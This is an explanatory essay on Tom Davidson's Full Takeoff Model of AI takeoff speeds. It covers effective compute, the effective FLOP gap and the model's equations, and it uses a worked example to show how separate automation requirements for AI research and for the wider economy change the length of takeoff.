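# Separate automation requirements for AI research and for the wider economy in models of AI takeoff

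## Effective compute, automated tasks and takeoff speed

In AI forecasting, "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from being able to do a modest share of human mental work to being able to do all of it. Estimates of its length range from months to decades, and several researchers have built mathematical models to narrow that range. These models usually include a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of the work of AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and those systems take over more of the work. The loop strengthens only as AI becomes able to do research tasks, which may not happen at the same time as it becomes able to do other jobs, such as accounting or teaching. Some modellers therefore set separate automation requirements for AI research and the rest of the economy.

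The best-known model of this kind is the Full Takeoff Model. Tom Davidson developed it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and the research institute Epoch wrote the code. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) summarises the model and the reasoning behind it, and his much longer *Takeoff speeds report* gives the details. Readers need a few of his terms to understand the model's results.

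### Effective compute

Developers train an AI system by running a very large number of arithmetic operations over data, and they count those operations in FLOP (floating-point operations). The raw count leaves out the quality of the algorithms. Since a developer with better algorithms can get the same capability from fewer FLOP, Davidson converts every training run into a common unit: the number of FLOP that would have produced the same capability with the algorithms of 2020. This is the run's effective compute, and it is the product of three quantities:

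effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Software efficiency equals 1 for the algorithms of 2020, and 10 for algorithms that get the same result from a tenth of the FLOP.

The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the rent of an A100, a chip common in AI work, at about $1 an hour and its output at about 1e14 FLOP per second (1e14 is a 1 followed by fourteen zeros). An hour has 3,600 seconds, so $1 buys 3.6e17 FLOP and $10 million buys 3.6e24, roughly the size of the largest training run Davidson knew of in mid-2022. With algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020, the same $10 million buys 3.6e25 FLOP of effective compute. With 2020 algorithms, getting that amount would take either $100 million or chips at a tenth of the price. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, or OOM.

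Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. In Davidson's illustration, spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software efficiency at 40%. Effective compute then grows at a continuously compounded 110% a year, or about half an OOM, so a rise of 6 OOMs takes about 13 years.

The definition makes the strong assumption that some quantity of compute, however vast, would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 methods, given a few years for experts to experiment. All later progress in algorithms then only reduces the compute needed. The framework does not account for a discovery that makes possible what no amount of 2020-style training could achieve, or for a shortage of training data. Davidson lists both among its limitations.

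### Which tasks count, and for how much

The other half of the framework concerns what AI can do. Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a workflow that a person could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes more than office work, since a plumber performs cognitive tasks when looking at a leak and deciding what to do about it, though not when turning the wrench.

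Because tasks differ in importance, Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by its share of total pay in 2020, which is the pay all workers received for time spent on the task divided by the total pay of all workers. For example, an economy might have two people who each work 40 hours a week, one at $60 an hour and the other at $20. If the first spends 10 hours on email and the second spends 4, email accounts for $680 of the $3,200 in total pay, so its weight is about 21%. "AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks" means that the weights of the cognitive tasks AI can perform sum to 20%. For tasks within research and development, the corresponding weight is the task's share of that research. The fixed 2020 weights are a simplification, since new tasks appear over time, and Davidson concedes that nobody has a straightforward way to measure the percentage in practice.

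He defines AI as able to *readily* perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their engineering and workflows, and could do so within one year if they made it a priority. An AI that could draft a firm's contracts only after the firm had spent five years reorganising its files would not meet this definition. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether it is one system or a large collection of specialised ones.

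To automate a task in Davidson's sense, AI must be able to perform it, and there must be enough runtime compute (the compute for running AI systems once they exist) to replace all the people who do it. If AI could perform half of all cognitive tasks but the world had only enough computing power to run a single copy, almost every worker would keep their job. If people write a billion emails a day, AI could automate email only when there is enough compute for it to write more than a billion comparable ones. In Davidson's central scenario, this second condition seldom causes delay, because he estimates that a world with enough compute to train AGI could run about 10 trillion copies. The condition matters more if AGI takes little compute to train and therefore arrives while computing power is scarcer.

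Regulation, habit and caution may keep AI out of jobs that it could do. Davidson's main measure leaves out these barriers, so it tracks what AI could automate rather than what it has automated.

### From one threshold to a curve

Davidson built on *Bio Anchors*, a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. Her estimate, based on analogies with biological systems and trends in machine learning, was a probability distribution with a median of about 1e35 FLOP. She then projected the effective compute of the largest training run, assuming that chips and algorithms would improve at steady exponential rates until they neared a limit. She forecast that transformative AI would arrive when this effective compute reached the amount required.

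In a model with a single threshold, a system trained with a tenth of the required compute does nothing to hasten the next one, even if it is useful. Davidson added a second point. He put the training requirement for AGI at 1e36 FLOP, one OOM above Cotra's median for transformative AI, because AGI is a higher bar. For AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, he chose 1e32. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post on the draft of his report, he explains that the model interpolates between the two points, which gives a curve that assigns a share of tasks to each level of effective compute. AI trained with 1e34 FLOP can therefore perform between 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks, and its work can speed up the research that leads to its successors. He calls the method for filling in the curve "pretty hacky" in the *Takeoff speeds report*.

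The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), with a plausible range of about 1 to 8 orders of magnitude.

That range is wide because the evidence is indirect and conflicting. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson's rough guess is that two more improvements of that size would take AI from doing a fifth of language tasks to doing all of them, which suggests a gap of about 5 OOMs. Extrapolations of language models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) also suggest a wide gap, because the models look likely to master some benchmarks with about 4 OOMs less compute than others, and tasks across the whole economy vary more than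 benchmarks do. The gap could be wider still if AI can learn some valuable tasks from feedback on a few seconds of work but needs feedback on a month of work to learn others.

Evidence from brains suggests a narrower gap. Among humans, a brain 10% larger goes with roughly 5 more IQ points. Extrapolating to a brain ten times the size gives a gain of over 100 points, enough to span most of the human range. An AI model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much compute to train, which implies a gap of 2 OOMs. As Davidson points out, this argument is weakened by placing all minds on one scale. Computers have uneven abilities; a calculator, for example, outdoes every human at long multiplication but can do little outside arithmetic. AI might likewise automate a fifth of the economy through narrow strengths while remaining very far from automating the rest. A better reason to expect a small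 gap is that the tasks in a job depend on one another. The definition of "readily" allows only one year to reorganise jobs so that these tasks can be done separately, so AI may automate little until it can do nearly the whole job.

The gap also depends on how much compute it takes to train AGI. When Davidson wrote, AI clearly could not do 20% of cognitive tasks, and he doubted that even 1e27 FLOP would be enough to train AI that could. If AGI requires 1e36 FLOP, the gap can therefore be no more than about 9 OOMs. His best guess for the gap would fall to 2 or 3 OOMs if AGI needed only 1e30 FLOP, and rise to 5 or 6 if it needed 1e38 or more.

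All these figures are assumptions from 2023, and some of the reasoning behind them dates from 2022. Based on market estimates of $10 billion to $100 billion a year, Davidson judged at the time that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. The points 1e32 and 1e36 are inputs to a calculation and do not measure where AI stands now.

### Takeoff speed

Davidson defines takeoff speed as the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them, so a smaller number means a faster takeoff. It roughly equals the effective FLOP gap divided by the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if the gap is 4 OOMs and effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, takeoff lasts about four years.

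The 20% starting point is a matter of judgement. Davidson thought 5% was too low, because one success such as self-driving vehicles might account for it, and 50% too high, because AI would already be transforming the world by then. At 20%, AI could add something like $10 trillion a year to the world economy. That is a fifth of what the world spends on labour, which is roughly half of world output of about $100 trillion.

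Other writers mean different things by takeoff. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom was concerned with the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, which begins where Davidson's period ends. Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. This definition measures AI's economic impact, which could lag years behind its capabilities.

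A wider gap makes takeoff slower but, if the requirement for AGI stays fixed, brings AGI sooner. AGI arrives sooner because the wider gap puts the 20% point at a lower level of effective compute, so AI starts to help with research earlier.

### Why it matters which work AI automates first

Davidson divides the cognitive tasks covered by the curve into two pools. The research pool contains the software and hardware research tasks that make AI better or cheaper, and the goods pool contains the tasks that produce goods and services in the general economy. Automating one pool affects AI progress differently from automating the other.

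Progress in the research pool directly affects two of the three factors of effective compute, software efficiency and FLOP per dollar. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed up that research by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by about 1.8. Automation in the goods pool has a less direct effect, mainly on the third factor, spending on compute, because a richer world can spend more on chips. Davidson assumes that two extra percentage points of world economic growth add two points to the growth of this spending, for instance raising it from 22% a year to 24%. He calls this assumption conservative, since an economy full of capable AI would probably put disproportionate effort into making more chips.

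In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson compares the two effects by calculating what share of tasks AI must automate before it contributes more to growth than rising human investment does. The share is about 25% for software and hardware research and about 45% for spending on compute. The second figure is higher largely because he attributes half of economic output to machines, buildings and other capital, which AI cannot replace. Both figures would be somewhat higher if his simplified calculation included bottlenecks, which are tasks not yet automated that hold up the rest.

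Suppose AI has just become able to automate 20% of the goods pool. If it can also automate only 20% of the research pool, AI research runs about 1.3 times as fast as it would with humans alone. If it can already automate 40% of the research pool, research runs about 1.8 times as fast, and the goods pool reaches full automation sooner. Estimates of takeoff speed therefore need to specify which pool they use, because the same takeoff lasts a different number of years when counted from 20% of the goods pool than from 20% of the research pool. The size of these effects depends on how much less effective compute it takes to automate research than to automate the same share of the wider economy, and modellers have had to choose that figure with little direct evidence.

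## The Full Takeoff Model and its two pools of tasks

The Full Takeoff Model simulates a world economy with three activities: software research, hardware research, and the production of goods and services. Software and hardware research draw on the research pool of tasks, while the production of goods and services draws on the goods pool. Epoch wrote the code and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where visitors can enter their own assumptions and see the results.

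Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives each activity a production function, a formula for calculating output from inputs. The inputs are capital (machines, buildings and equipment), human labour, effective compute for running AI, the share of tasks AI has automated, and total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy gets out of its other inputs. Labour and total factor productivity follow paths that do not depend on the rest of the model. The simulation calculates everything else in steps, and the output of each step determines the capital, compute and automation available in the next.

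### One step of the simulation

Each step of the model starts from the world's stock of chips. Part of that stock goes to the largest training run, whose effective compute is its FLOP multiplied by software efficiency. Davidson assumes the world will "wake up" to the economic potential of AI when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. From then on, the fraction of the world's chips used in the largest run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap.

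The effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can perform in each pool. The simulation then checks whether there is enough compute to run that AI in place of the people who do those tasks. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the central estimate is that matching one worker takes 1e17 FLOP per second for AGI and 1e15 for AI that can do 20% of tasks, both with 2020 algorithms. The runtime requirements span 2 orders of magnitude, compared with 4 for training. Davidson argues that the runtime span is narrower because a tenfold increase in runtime compute typically goes with a hundredfold increase in training compute. He also argues that training AI on longer tasks takes more compute, but running the finished system does not.

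At each step of the model, AI does the tasks it has automated, and people divide their time evenly among the others. Human investment in research also grows from step to step. For software research, Davidson assumes it grows 20% a year before the world wakes up to AI's potential and 25% a year afterwards. For hardware research, he assumes about 4% and then 17%.

The simulation adds new research to all earlier research and converts the total into better technology. The conversion depends on the returns to research (r), the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. For hardware, Davidson uses an r of 5.2, the ratio of two growth rates from 2006 to 2022. The FLOP per dollar of graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, grew at 28% a year, while cumulative research spending grew at 5.4%. The evidence for software is weaker. Algorithms for a standard image-recognition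 test improved at about 52% a year from 2012 to 2020, while research input in computer vision grew at about 20%, which suggests an r of about 2.5. Davidson halves this to 1.25, partly because researchers get quick feedback on a familiar test and would get less when training something nobody has built before. In the simulation, both values of r fall towards zero as chips and algorithms approach physical limits.

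The goods pool produces the world's output, and a share of that output is spent on chips. These join the existing stock, so the next step begins with more chips and better algorithms. Software improvements take effect sooner than hardware improvements because a new algorithm can run on every existing chip immediately. A new chip design has no effect until factories produce the chips, and the factories may need new equipment first.

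### Simplified equations for the three activities

The *Takeoff speeds report* explains the effect of automation with Cobb-Douglas functions, a standard form in economics that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. An input with a larger power matters more. Leaving out constants, the three functions are:

software research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

hardware research input = K^0.3 × L^(0.7(1−f)) × C^(0.7f)

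output of goods and services = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1−f)) × C^(0.5f)

L, C and K are the amounts of human labour, effective compute for running AI, and capital used in the activity, and f is the share of its cognitive tasks that AI has automated. When f is 0, compute drops out of the equation and people do all the cognitive work. As f rises, the equation puts more weight on compute and less on labour, and when f is 1, labour drops out.

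The exponents on capital of 0, 0.3 and 0.5 represent work that neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson bases the 0.3 on cost data for research in general, where labour's share is between 65% and 90% depending on how some spending is classified. The 0.5 for goods and services comes from labour's share of world income, which is about half. He treats all of that share as pay for cognitive work, and concedes that this overstates the cognitive share of world output. The zero for software is also a simplification, because the full model includes a fixed share of software research for the physical compute that runs experiments.

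Because the inputs multiply, the result's growth rate is the sum of the inputs' growth rates, each multiplied by its exponent. Suppose AI has automated 20% of the tasks in all three activities, the effective compute for running AI grows at 100% a year, and human investment grows at Davidson's rates for the period after the world wakes up. Software research input then grows at 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100%, or 40% a year, instead of the 25% from people alone. Hardware research input grows at about 29% instead of 17%. In the goods pool, AI adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 100%, or 10 percentage points, to output growth. Davidson adds the same 10 points to the growth of world spending on chips, which rises from 22% to 32%.

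If these rates continued, software efficiency would eventually grow at 1.25 × 40%, or 50% a year, and FLOP per dollar at about 150%. FLOP per dollar would take a long time to reach that rate because it depends on cumulative research, and the total from past decades is large compared with a few years of faster work. Davidson calculates that if annual spending on hardware research went from growing 5% a year to growing 17%, the cumulative total would take about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year.

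### The feedback loops

More effective compute increases each activity's output in two ways. It allows a larger training run, so AI can automate more tasks, and it allows more copies of AI to work on each task already automated. The higher output in turn increases effective compute. With two effects on each of three activities, there are six feedback loops.

The feedback loops through research speed up progress the most. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* give a rough estimate of how growth changes during takeoff. Growth in software efficiency rises from about 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year to 0.8, and growth in FLOP per dollar rises from 0.1 to 0.2, mainly because AI helps with the research. Growth in spending on the largest training run falls from 0.5 OOMs a year to 0.3 as budgets and the supply of chips run into limits. Overall, growth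 in effective compute rises from about 1 OOM a year to 1.3.

Once AI does all the research, r determines whether a research loop can keep accelerating by itself. Suppose that 1,000 AIs do all software research and take a year to double the total research done so far. The next doubling requires twice as much work. If r is exactly 1, software efficiency has also doubled, so the same chips can run 2,000 AIs and the second doubling also takes a year. If r is above 1, the chips can run more than 2,000 AIs and the second doubling takes less than a year, so progress accelerates even if nobody makes another chip. Davidson's value of 1.25 is only a little above this threshold, and r may have fallen below it by the time AI can do all the research.

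For hardware, the corresponding condition is that r multiplied by the cognitive share of the work exceeds 1. Davidson's figures are 5.2 for r and 0.7 for the cognitive share, so the product is about 3.6, well above 1. The loop is still delayed by the time factories take to make the new chips.

### Bottlenecks from tasks that AI cannot do

The Cobb-Douglas equations overstate the effect of partial automation. Under them, when AI has automated half of software research, a hundredfold increase in compute raises research input tenfold, and a ten-thousandfold increase raises it a hundredfold, however few people remain to do the other half. A real laboratory with unlimited programming help would still have to wait for people to decide what to test.

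The full model therefore uses a more flexible form with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For equally important tasks, and leaving capital aside, one can write it as:

input = [average over all tasks of (work done on the task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) controls how well plentiful work on one task makes up for scarce work on another. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and more negative values mean tighter bottlenecks. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which he bases on evidence he calls only weakly relevant.

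The formula determines the size of the bottleneck. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 1 − x and do 1/(1−x) times as much work on each. The smallest possible gain in total input is 1/(1−x), which occurs when AI does as much work on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs. The largest is 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ), which occurs when AI does unlimited work on its tasks. The terms for those tasks in the average then shrink to zero, because a very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. When ρ is −0.5, the largest gain is 1/(1−x)³.

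Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies research input by between 1.25 and about 2. The range is 2 to 8 for 50% automation and 4 to 64 for 75%. Davidson guesses that research would run 1.3 times as fast with 20% automation and 1.8 times as fast with 40%, both near the bottom of their ranges. The upper end of the range rises steeply at high levels of automation, so the last research tasks that AI automates have a large effect on the speed of progress.

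Capital also limits how much AGI can increase output and speed up research. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would increase world output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a lower figure for output, about fourfold. On either figure, a fixed stock of equipment limits goods production much more than it limits research.

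### The requirement ratio

None of these equations requires research to be easier for AI than other work. That assumption enters through the requirement ratio, k, which compares the two pools at the same level of automation:

k = effective compute needed to automate x% of the goods pool ÷ effective compute needed to automate x% of the research pool

The compute here is mainly training compute, since a shortage of compute for running AI seldom delays automation in the model. If k is 1, the two pools reach every level of automation at the same time. If k is 10 at every level, automating any given share of research takes a tenth of the effective compute needed to automate the same share of the wider economy. On a logarithmic scale, the curve for research has the same shape as the curve for goods but lies one order of magnitude lower.

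The value of k alone does not specify the two curves, because a modeller can raise it either by making research easier to automate or by making goods production harder to automate. Davidson's terms suggest the first method. AGI has to do nearly all cognitive tasks, so when k is above 1, the harder goods pool determines the requirement for AGI. If that requirement stays at 1e36 FLOP and the requirement for 20% of the goods pool stays at 1e32 FLOP, the research requirements are those two figures divided by k. A larger k then makes research speed up earlier and AGI arrive sooner. With the second method, the research requirements would stay the same and a larger k would delay AGI.

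Davidson's summary of the model describes the ratio in words but gives no conservative, best-guess or aggressive figure. Software and hardware research appear to share a ratio, because the summary refers to "software and hardware R&D" (research and development) as a unit, and the diagram in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has one box for automating R&D beside one for goods and services. It is less clear whether runtime requirements have their own ratio, because the summary mentions only lower training requirements.

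Davidson writes that by the time AI can readily automate 20% of economic tasks, it may already have automated 40% of research tasks. If the tasks in the goods pool are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1e32 and 1e36 FLOP, each OOM adds 20 percentage points, so a lead of 20 points corresponds to 1 OOM, or a k of 10. This suggests that the requirements for research, which Davidson calls "slightly lower", could be lower by a factor of ten. This is a rough estimate, because the 40% is an illustration and the model's curve need not be a straight line.

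It is also unclear whether the best-guess run includes any such advantage. Davidson describes the lower requirements as a feature of the model. But he also says that takeoff is faster in the Monte Carlo analysis (10,000 runs with randomly drawn parameter values) than in the best-guess run partly because the Monte Carlo analysis allows for the possibility that research is easier to automate. The most natural reading is that k is 1 in the best-guess run.

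The two statements are compatible if the range for k is lopsided. Davidson draws each parameter from between its conservative and best-guess values half the time, and from between its best-guess and aggressive values the other half. If the best guess were 3, the conservative value 1 and the aggressive value 100 (figures invented for illustration), research would be slightly easier to automate in the best-guess run and much easier in many of the random runs. A footnote in the summary supports this reading. According to the footnote, the Monte Carlo gives weight to research being "significantly easier" to automate, in which case AI would have automated most of it by the time it could automate 20% of the general economy. On the evenly spread curve, "most" implies a k above about 30. The best-guess value can't be determined without the underlying numbers.

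The meaning of the aggressive value is also uncertain. Davidson describes the conservative and aggressive values as the limits of the range, while Epoch AI's instructions for the code, *Full Takeoff Model*, treat them as the 5th and 95th percentiles. On Epoch's account, one draw in twenty would have a k beyond the aggressive value.

Davidson discards random draws implying that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research. A draw with a very large k is therefore kept only if its other parameters still put most research tasks beyond the AI of 2023.

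### Differences between the pools when k is 1

Even when the two pools have equal requirements, AI starts to contribute more than rising human investment at about 25% automation in research and about 45% in spending on compute. Davidson finds these thresholds by assuming that effective compute grows at 100% a year, multiplying that rate by the fraction of tasks automated (f) and by the cognitive share of the work, and solving for the f at which the product equals the growth rate of human investment.

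| | Software research | Hardware research | Spending on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive share of the work | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Growth of human investment after the world wakes up | 25% a year | 17% a year | 22% a year |
| Share automated when AI contributes more | 25% | 24% | 44% |

Capital's larger role in goods production explains all of the difference between software research and spending, but only a little over half of the difference between hardware research and spending. The rest comes from the faster growth of human investment in chip production, which raises the threshold AI has to meet.

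The thresholds depend heavily on the 100% growth rate. If effective compute grew at 50% a year, each would double, and AI would have to automate almost 90% of the goods pool before it outweighed human investment as a driver of spending on compute. The calculation also gives people their full weight even as AI takes over tasks. Using their reduced weight of 1 − f lowers the software threshold to 20%. Bottlenecks raise that threshold, and in a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report* Davidson guesses that about 35% would be more realistic.

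He also gives AGI a larger productivity advantage over people in research than in producing goods. For research, he estimates a tenfold gain from thinking faster, a threefold gain from working without sleep or leisure, and a twofold gain from better motivation, which multiply to 60. Speed matters in research because one very fast researcher avoids the duplicated effort of many people working in parallel. He doubts that speed helps much in producing goods, so he omits that gain there, which leaves an advantage of 6. An AGI in research therefore replaces ten times as many workers as an AGI with the same computing power in the goods pool. This works like a runtime ratio of 10, whether or not the model has a parameter of that name.

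The research workforce is also tiny compared with the world's workforce, and Davidson assumes AI research gets a lot of compute. After the world wakes up to AI's potential, the share of the world's compute that runs AI for software research rises quickly to about 10% in the *Takeoff speeds report*, or about 20% in the summary. The model does not concentrate AI on building chip factories in a comparable way.

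This abundance matters most in a variant of the model where extra thinking time can make up for a smaller training run. For instance, a system might write a hundred solutions to a problem and choose the best. With so much compute per researcher, AI can then fully automate software research much earlier, even if research tasks have the same training requirements as tasks elsewhere in the economy.

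### Research outside AI

The research pool covers only research that improves algorithms and chips. In the model, AI can help make existing medicines, but its discovery of new drugs does not raise productivity, because automation does not affect total factor productivity.

Davidson acknowledges that including general research would make takeoff faster. He thinks the difference would be modest because AI would initially raise output more by producing goods than by inventing them. In standard growth models, doubling all the inputs to production doubles output immediately, but doubling the inputs to research only doubles the pace of invention, which takes years to show up in output. The returns to research are also much lower in the wider economy than in chip design. Davidson uses an average r of about one third for the economy as a whole, taken from the economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder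 to Find?*. With that value, doubling all the research ever done raises productivity by 26%, so doubling productivity takes eight times as much cumulative research.

He also gives two reasons why this argument may understate the role of general research. People eventually want new kinds of goods more than larger amounts of the old ones, so production may need invention to keep growing. Production may also face more technical, social and regulatory barriers to automation than research does. If so, AI could transform laboratories in many fields while factories and services changed slowly. General research would then need its own pool, with requirements perhaps closer to those of AI research than to the wider economy's.

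### Delays in putting AI to work

The simulation puts AI to work as soon as it is capable enough and there is enough compute to run it. Davidson lists this as a limitation, since delays in deployment would postpone the effects of early systems and make takeoff slower. He does not expect long delays in AI research or chip production, which don't deal directly with the public and so face less regulation and less resistance from customers who distrust AI. He still expects some delay, and his personal estimates make takeoff about 30% longer than in the simulation, partly to account for delays in using AI in AI research.

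The simulation also moves people instantly from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Davidson considers this a serious error only when AI takes over whole jobs. A translator whose entire job disappears may need years to retrain, but a programmer who no longer writes routine code can start planning experiments the same day. If AI automates most jobs in AI research piece by piece, the error will be smaller there than in much of the economy.

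Assuming shorter delays in research is different from assuming a k above 1, because delays concern calendar time and k concerns effective compute, but the one-year limit in Davidson's definition of "readily" connects the two. Suppose that one AI system could handle insurance claims after three years of reorganisation, and that a more capable one could take over the existing procedures within months. Only the second system meets the definition, so the model treats the slow reorganisation as a higher training requirement. Obstacles that are more common in the wider economy than in AI research would increase k in this way. Legal bans and public distrust would not, because the definition excludes them.

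### A fixed list of tasks in order of difficulty

The model treats each pool as a fixed list of tasks, which AI automates in order of the effective compute each requires. But automation also creates new tasks. People who once wrote code may instead check code written by a thousand AI systems, a task that hardly existed in 2020.

Davidson's answer in the *Takeoff speeds report* relies on the CES form. When AI automates a task, output on that task rises and its importance falls, so the tasks left to people make up a growing share of the total. Agriculture, for example, has shrunk as a share of the economy, while education and health care, which are harder to automate, have grown. He proposes treating new tasks as new uses of the old tasks that AI cannot yet do. This works if the new tasks are about as hard as the remaining old ones, but not if they are harder than anything on the original list,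 because the model leaves nothing for people to do once AI can do every task on the list. If research generates such tasks faster than the rest of the economy does, a k based on the tasks of 2020 will be too high.

The order of the tasks is also open to doubt. What AI can learn depends on data and training environments as well as effective compute. Practice material for programming is easy to produce because a computer can check automatically whether a program runs, but it is harder to check whether a research direction was wise. Two tasks with the same position on the list could therefore become automatable years apart. The variant with extra thinking time complicates the order further, since several combinations of training and running compute may then suffice for the same task.

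A constant ratio adds an assumption that the fixed list does not need. Many tasks occur in both pools, and writing a program to a given specification presumably takes much the same AI at a chip designer as at a bank. If research is easier to automate, one likely reason is that such tasks make up more of its work. That would increase k at low and middle levels of automation but would not affect the hardest tasks. If choosing a promising line of research is as hard for AI as anything else in the economy, AI could automate 20% of research with a tenth of the compute required for 20% of the goods pool, but still need as much compute to automate all of research as to automate the whole goods pool. The ratio would then fall from 10 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end.

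## A worked example of changing the ratio

A small calculation can show how the requirement ratio (k) affects takeoff speed. It uses some of Davidson's inputs, but the results are illustrative and do not come from the Full Takeoff Model.

### The assumptions

In the example, AI can automate 20% of the goods pool when the effective compute of the largest training run reaches 1e32 FLOP. This share rises by 20 percentage points with each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, from zero at 1e31 to 100% at 1e36. Each threshold for the research pool is log10(k) OOMs lower. When k is 10, AI can automate 20% of research at 1e31 and all of it at 1e35.

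Davidson estimates that effective compute grows by an average of 0.5 OOMs a year from human investment alone, without help from AI. Growth starts at about 0.7 OOMs a year and falls to about 0.4 once the largest training run can no longer use a rising fraction of the world's AI chips. At the average rate, a gap of 4 OOMs takes 8 years to cross.

AI speeds this up by taking over research tasks, which lets people concentrate on the rest:

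growth in effective compute = 0.5 OOMs a year ÷ share of research that AI cannot yet automate

If AI can automate 60% of research, people do the other 40%, and growth is 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1.25 OOMs a year. The formula would give infinite growth once AI could automate all research, so the example caps the speed-up at 10, which is reached when AI can automate 90%. This cap is not especially high, since Davidson expects AGI to increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

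### Goods takeoff at different values of k

At a constant 0.5 OOMs a year, each OOM takes 2 years. With the speed-up, it takes 2 years multiplied by the average share of research left to people while effective compute crosses that OOM. When k is 1, people's share falls from 80% to 60% between 1e32 and 1e33, an average of 70%, so the first OOM takes 1.4 years. The next two take 1.0 and 0.6 years. The speed-up reaches its cap halfway through the last OOM. The first half takes 0.15 years, and the second half, at 5 OOMs a year, takes 0.1. The takeoff lasts 3.25 years in total.

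When k is 10, AI can already automate 40% of research at the start of goods takeoff, as in Davidson's illustration. People's share of research then falls from 60% to 40% over the first order of magnitude, which takes 1.0 years instead of 1.4.

| | k = 1 | k = 3.2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research AI can automate at 1e32 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Years from 1e32 to 1e33 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
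| Years from 1e33 to 1e34 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Years from 1e34 to 1e35 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Years from 1e35 to 1e36 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Goods takeoff, in years | 3.25 | 2.6 | 2.05 | 1.25 |

Raising k from 1 to 10 shortens goods takeoff by 1.2 years. It removes the slowest 1.4 years from the start and adds 0.2 years at the end, when AI can already do all research and progress runs at the cap. Raising k from 10 to 100 removes 1.0 years and adds another 0.2, which shortens takeoff by 0.8 years. Each further factor of ten shortens takeoff by less because progress was already faster in the stretch it removes. Once k is above about 3,000, AI can automate at least 90% of research when goods takeoff begins, and takeoff lasts 0.8 years no matter how much larger k gets.

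Most of the reduction from 8 years comes from automating research at all. With k at 1, automation saves 4.75 years, and raising k to 10 saves 1.2 more.

These results assume a constant k. If k instead fell from 10 at 20% automation to 1 at full automation, research automation would rise from 20% at 1e31 to 100% at 1e36, or 16 percentage points per OOM. AI could automate 36% of research when goods takeoff began, and goods takeoff would last about 2.6 years, about as long as with a constant k of 3.2. About half the benefit of a k of 10 therefore depends on research staying easier to automate than goods production through the last tasks.

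### Takeoff measured on research tasks

The research pool takes 3.25 years to go from 20% to 100% automation for every constant k. This is because, in the example, the pace of progress depends only on how much research AI can automate, and the rise from 20% to 100% always takes a 4-OOM increase in effective compute. Changing k changes only the level of effective compute at which that rise starts.

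The goods takeoff gets shorter because it covers a later part of the sequence. With k at 10, the research takeoff starts at 1e31 and lasts 3.25 years. The goods takeoff starts at 1e32, 1.4 years after the research takeoff starts, and ends 0.2 years after the research takeoff ends, so it lasts 3.25 − 1.4 + 0.2 = 2.05 years.

Davidson gives much the same explanation in a footnote to the summary published by Open Philanthropy. Raising k from 1 to 10 reduces takeoff by more than a third when it is measured on the goods pool, but someone who measures it on research tasks could therefore conclude that k hardly matters.

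The length of research's takeoff stays exactly constant only if the two lines have the same slope. In the version where k shrinks from 10 to 1, research takes 5 OOMs to go from 20% to 100%, and its takeoff lengthens to about 4.1 years.

### Lowering research requirements or raising goods requirements

Either lowering the research requirements or raising the goods requirements can raise k from 1 to 10. The goods takeoff is the same either way, but the date of full automation differs. Evidence that AI learns to design experiments more easily than expected would support lowering the research requirements, while evidence that AI struggles with hospital work would support raising the goods requirements.

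The next table starts the clock at 1e31 FLOP. At that level AI can automate nothing in either pool when k is 1.

| | k = 1 | k = 10, research requirements lowered | k = 10, goods requirements raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research goes from 20% to 100% | 1e32 to 1e36 | 1e31 to 1e35 | 1e32 to 1e36 |
| Goods pool goes from 20% to 100% | 1e32 to 1e36 | 1e32 to 1e36 | 1e33 to 1e37 |
| Years until 20% of the goods pool | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
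| Goods takeoff, in years | 3.25 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Years until 100% of research | 5.05 | 3.25 | 5.05 |
| Years until 100% of the goods pool | 5.05 | 3.45 | 5.25 |

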